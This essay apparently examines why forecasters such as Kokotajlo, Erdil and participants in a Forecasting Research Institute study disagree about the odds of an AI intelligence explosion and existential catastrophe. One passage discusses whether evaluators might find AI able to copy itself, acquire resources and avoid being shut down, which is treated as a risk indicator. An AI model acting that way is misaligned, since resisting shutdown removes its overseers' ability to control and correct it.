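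An AI like that would bring about a singularity in almost any sense of the word. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, Alexander's answers imply at least a 6 percent chance that such an AI will exist by 2029 (0.25 × 0.25) and at least a 56 percent chance by 2095 (0.75 × 0.75). Someone quoting him on "the singularity" could report 6, 56 or 75 percent. He also expects AI to surpass the greatest human experts before it has taken over half of knowledge work, so an economist tracking employment would date the change years later than a computer scientist tracking AI's abilities.

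Mowshowitz counts six things people mean when they say how much time is left, from the arrival of an AI with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions from premises about facts, causes and morals. Disagreements about definitions are the easiest to settle, because settling them requires no new knowledge about AI. They can also be very large, since Alexander's own estimates vary twelvefold depending only on the event and date chosen.

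### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Kokotajlo and Erdil were discussing roughly the same event. Erdil calls it a software-only singularity, in which the software loop that Forethought models runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate all AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens.

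Erdil said this loop was the main difference between them, and a disagreement about it could produce the whole gap. Suppose Kokotajlo gives full automation of AI research a 70 percent chance before 2029 and, if that happens, a 75 percent chance of setting off an explosion in time. His overall figure is then about 53 percent. Someone who agreed with him about automation but put the chance of an explosion at only 30 percent would get 21 percent. The published estimates of r, the returns to research, are too uncertain to rule out either view of the loop.

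Neither man gave a figure for 2100, but to be consistent, each must give a probability for the century at least as high as his probability for the years before 2029. That means more than 50 percent for Kokotajlo and at least 20 percent for Erdil. In conversation Erdil said "10-20%" over the next three years, so his minimum could be 10 percent. Even then, Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, gives the next three years alone the "double digits" that Tallinn gave a hard takeoff for the whole century.

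The totals for 2100 also depend on how likely an explosion is later if none has come by 2029. The table takes Kokotajlo's "over 50 percent" to be 55:

| Chance of an explosion in 2029–2100 if none comes earlier | Erdil's total for 2100 | Kokotajlo's total for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 55% |
| 25% | 40% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 78% |

If they agree about the later decades, Kokotajlo's figure is at most 2.75 times Erdil's and possibly only 1.3 times. They may disagree, because Erdil could think that a loop too weak to take off by 2029 will probably stay too weak. But Kokotajlo would have to consider that too, since three years without a takeoff would be evidence against his view of the loop.

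Erdil is much more sceptical about the next few years than about the century. His median date for full automation is 2040, so he gives it a better than even chance by 2100. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation with it, his two figures imply a chance of about 11 percent a year until 2029 and about 4 percent a year from then until 2040. The drop makes sense for someone who doesn't know whether the loop works but expects to find out soon. If the 4 percent continued after 2040, he would give full automation about a 95 percent chance by 2100. An earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, with Erdil and Besiroglu as guests, has a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", so his dates seem to have become earlier too. In 2023 the two gave even odds to explosive growth this century.

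Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which is easy to misread. Kokotajlo gives full automation of AI research only slightly better than even odds in 2027, so superintelligence would be more likely than not that year only if it followed automation almost certainly and within months. He may mean that 2027 is the most likely single year, which could be true with a probability of only 20 percent if every other year has less. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) caused the same confusion with *AI 2027*, and later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

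### Sceptics and worried forecasters in pairs

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides had simply not understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They matched them with eleven worried participants, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well.

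The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century". Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues' main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate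 among the sceptics, 2 percent, was still below the lowest in the worried group, 2.4 percent. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

Their answers to other questions are more useful for judging the chance of a singularity:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
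| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics and the worried participants both expected very capable AI to arrive this century and gave almost the same probability, but the worried participants thought rapid growth was twenty times as likely as the sceptics did. The highest estimate for rapid growth among the sceptics was 11 percent, below the lowest among the worried participants, which was 15 percent. As in the 2022 tournament, but more clearly, most of the gap comes from beliefs about what happens after human-level AI arrives.

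The sceptics named several bottlenecks. AI that can do 95 percent of cognitive tasks may still leave many important ones to people, as self-driving cars did for years. Robots may lag behind software. Companies or governments may decide not to use powerful AI widely because of its cost or dangers. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, compared with 4 percent in the worried group.

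### Evidence that would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, but even the best would have done little to resolve the disagreement. The strongest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. In a typical pair, the sceptic initially put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the worried participant put it at 22.9 percent. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 percentage points, because the worried participant would become much more worried. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, the pair could expect the answer to narrow the gap by about one point, or 5 percent.

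The sceptics gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave it 10 percent. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But in 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.12 percent after such a result, and the median worried participant expected to put it at 20 percent.

Each group would change its estimates most if people it already trusted changed theirs. If the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise about tenfold, to 1 percent. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall from 25 percent to 6, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. These reactions are reasonable if each group thinks that only its own experts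 respond to good evidence. A new survey of either group would therefore persuade hardly anyone in the other.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group multiplied the probabilities of all the things that would have to go right for it to survive. As with Nielsen's three steps, the result depends on how many parts someone divides the question into.

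Priors this far apart take a lot of evidence to reconcile. Probabilities of 2 percent and 43 percent for rapid growth correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 37, and under Bayes's rule that factor stays the same as long as the two sides agree on how strong each new piece of evidence is. If they both saw evidence 50 times more likely if such growth is coming than if it isn't, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 51 percent and the worried participant's to 97 percent. They would still disagree, but both would take the possibility very seriously. Bottlenecks and priors are hard to separate, because someone who expects slow change in general will also find each bottleneck more plausible.

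### Whom organizers ask

The twentyfold gap exaggerates how far apart forecasters usually are, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked people for their disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, which didn't select participants that way, experts' probability of growth above 15 percent by 2100 was about seven times that of superforecasters. Company researchers and academics also differed in Field's interviews, though that difference wasn't quantified. The choice of group can therefore easily change a published estimate severalfold. But the group matters mostly because its members share priors and views on bottlenecks, so adding the effect of selection to the effect of priors would count much of the same difference twice.

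People who expect a singularity are also more likely to spend years studying one. Open Philanthropy paid for the paired study, and its staff helped choose the worried participants. Open Philanthropy also published Davidson's prior, Cotra's brain-based estimate and Roodman's growth curve. The number of detailed analyses that treat a singularity as a serious possibility therefore partly reflects how many people found the idea worth funding. That is no reason to think any of this work is wrong, and Davidson's prior is fairly low.

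Some forecasters also base their estimates partly on other people's, as Tallinn did with his recent timeline. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and leans toward Lifland's later dates, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

Estimates also differ because people see different parts of AI in their work. After Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day replied that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness, and he still thinks it naive to expect today's models to automate all office work. But his forecast depends on AI research, where results are easier to check, so he and his reader could both be accurately describing what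 they see.

### What people gain from their answers

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their companies need investors to believe that AGI is close. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such predictions might well be marketing hype, but that many researchers inside the companies believe them, as do many outside, including him. Outsiders have incentives too. A group known for short timelines gets attention when it shortens them again, and academics in Field's interviews feared that taking an intelligence explosion seriously would damage their reputations.

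Incentives poorly predict how Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree. Erdil works for a leading AI company and earlier helped launch Mechanize, a start-up devoted to automating all work, yet he gives a later date than Kokotajlo, who has left OpenAI and wants companies to slow down. Patel was publicly known for doubting short timelines when he changed his mind. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He moved the date closer because of METR's findings and AI's progress on tasks with answers that computers can check.

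Todd measured a bias of up to a year in company leaders' forecasts. An error of that size matters a great deal to an investor, but it hardly changes a probability for 2100. Incentives probably affect which estimates become famous more than they affect what careful forecasters believe.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Karnofsky doubted in 2011 that he and Tallinn had well-defined probabilities to argue about, and the paired study gives critics good evidence for similar doubts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the worried group how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI had killed people in two separate incidents, the second much worse than the first. The median answer was 37 percent when participants had ten minutes, well above the group's usual 25 percent, but 17 percent when they had about an hour. After more thought, the group treated the same event as a reason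 to lower its estimate rather than raise it, perhaps because a clear warning might lead governments to act.

Rosenberg and colleagues also admit that nobody has shown people can forecast technology well over such long periods. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. Several participants called their own figures rough guesses. Even in the Patel debate, "10-20%" over three years became "around 20%" before 2029, which is a shorter period. On this view, a figure like 17 percent is falsely precise, because it looks like a measurement but reflects only a general feeling.

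The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Suppose a government could prevent a disaster by spending $1 for every $50 the disaster would cost. The spending is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 2 percent chance of happening. A minister who rejects the spending because "nobody can put a number on this" is acting as though the chance were below 2 percent, without having to defend that belief.

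That reply is right about decisions, but it proves less than people often claim. The minister's choice shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 2 percent. She may also doubt that the measure would work, as Amodei did when he warned that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off. A range is often enough to make a decision, and it is a more honest report of what most forecasters know.

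Patel treats Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures as odds to act on, and neither man presented his as the output of a model. Patel reports that the two agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 percent isn't huge and that either figure calls for a realistic plan. If the figures are read as betting odds, Kokotajlo should want to buy, and Erdil to sell, a 35-cent ticket that pays a dollar if an intelligence explosion happens before 2029. Anyone can check such odds for consistency, including what they imply for 2100, but they don't have the authority of a measurement. Real bets are also awkward because the winner might have little use for the money after a singularity.

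The difference matters only for decisions that would be justified at one figure but not the other. A precaution worth taking at 5 percent is justified on both men's estimates. A costly halt to AI development might make sense at 50 percent but not at 20. Erdil does think it is too early for a halt, though the case for one also depends on what it would achieve.

### Why so many people say ten percent

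People who have thought about a singularity without reaching a firm view often put its probability at 10 percent or a little more. Anyone who says 1 percent is claiming to know that something will almost certainly prevent it, which is the kind of insight Nielsen thought nobody had, and anyone who goes above 50 percent has to believe that it will happen. Ten percent is a round number that lets people take the idea seriously without committing to it, and "double digits" is even easier to say because it is so vague.

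Such answers are also common in surveys on the related question of disaster. In a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers may reflect uncertainty more than any particular evidence, though newspapers can truthfully report that a third or more of the field sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

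A statement is evidence only to the extent that people would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose unsure people say "at least 10 percent" 80 percent of the time if a singularity is coming and 70 percent of the time if it is not. One such answer should raise a 10 percent credence in a singularity to about 11 percent. A hundred such answers would favour a singularity by more than 600,000 to one if their errors were independent. But nearly all of these people give the answer for the same reason, that they don't know, so their errors are not independent and a hundred answers are hardly stronger evidence than one.

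The same reasoning applies to people who say "under 1 percent" because predictions of enormous change usually fail. An estimate is more informative when it depends on something that could have turned out differently. Erdil's 20 percent depends on how well software can improve without more chips, and an experiment that settled this could move his estimate toward zero or well above 50 percent.
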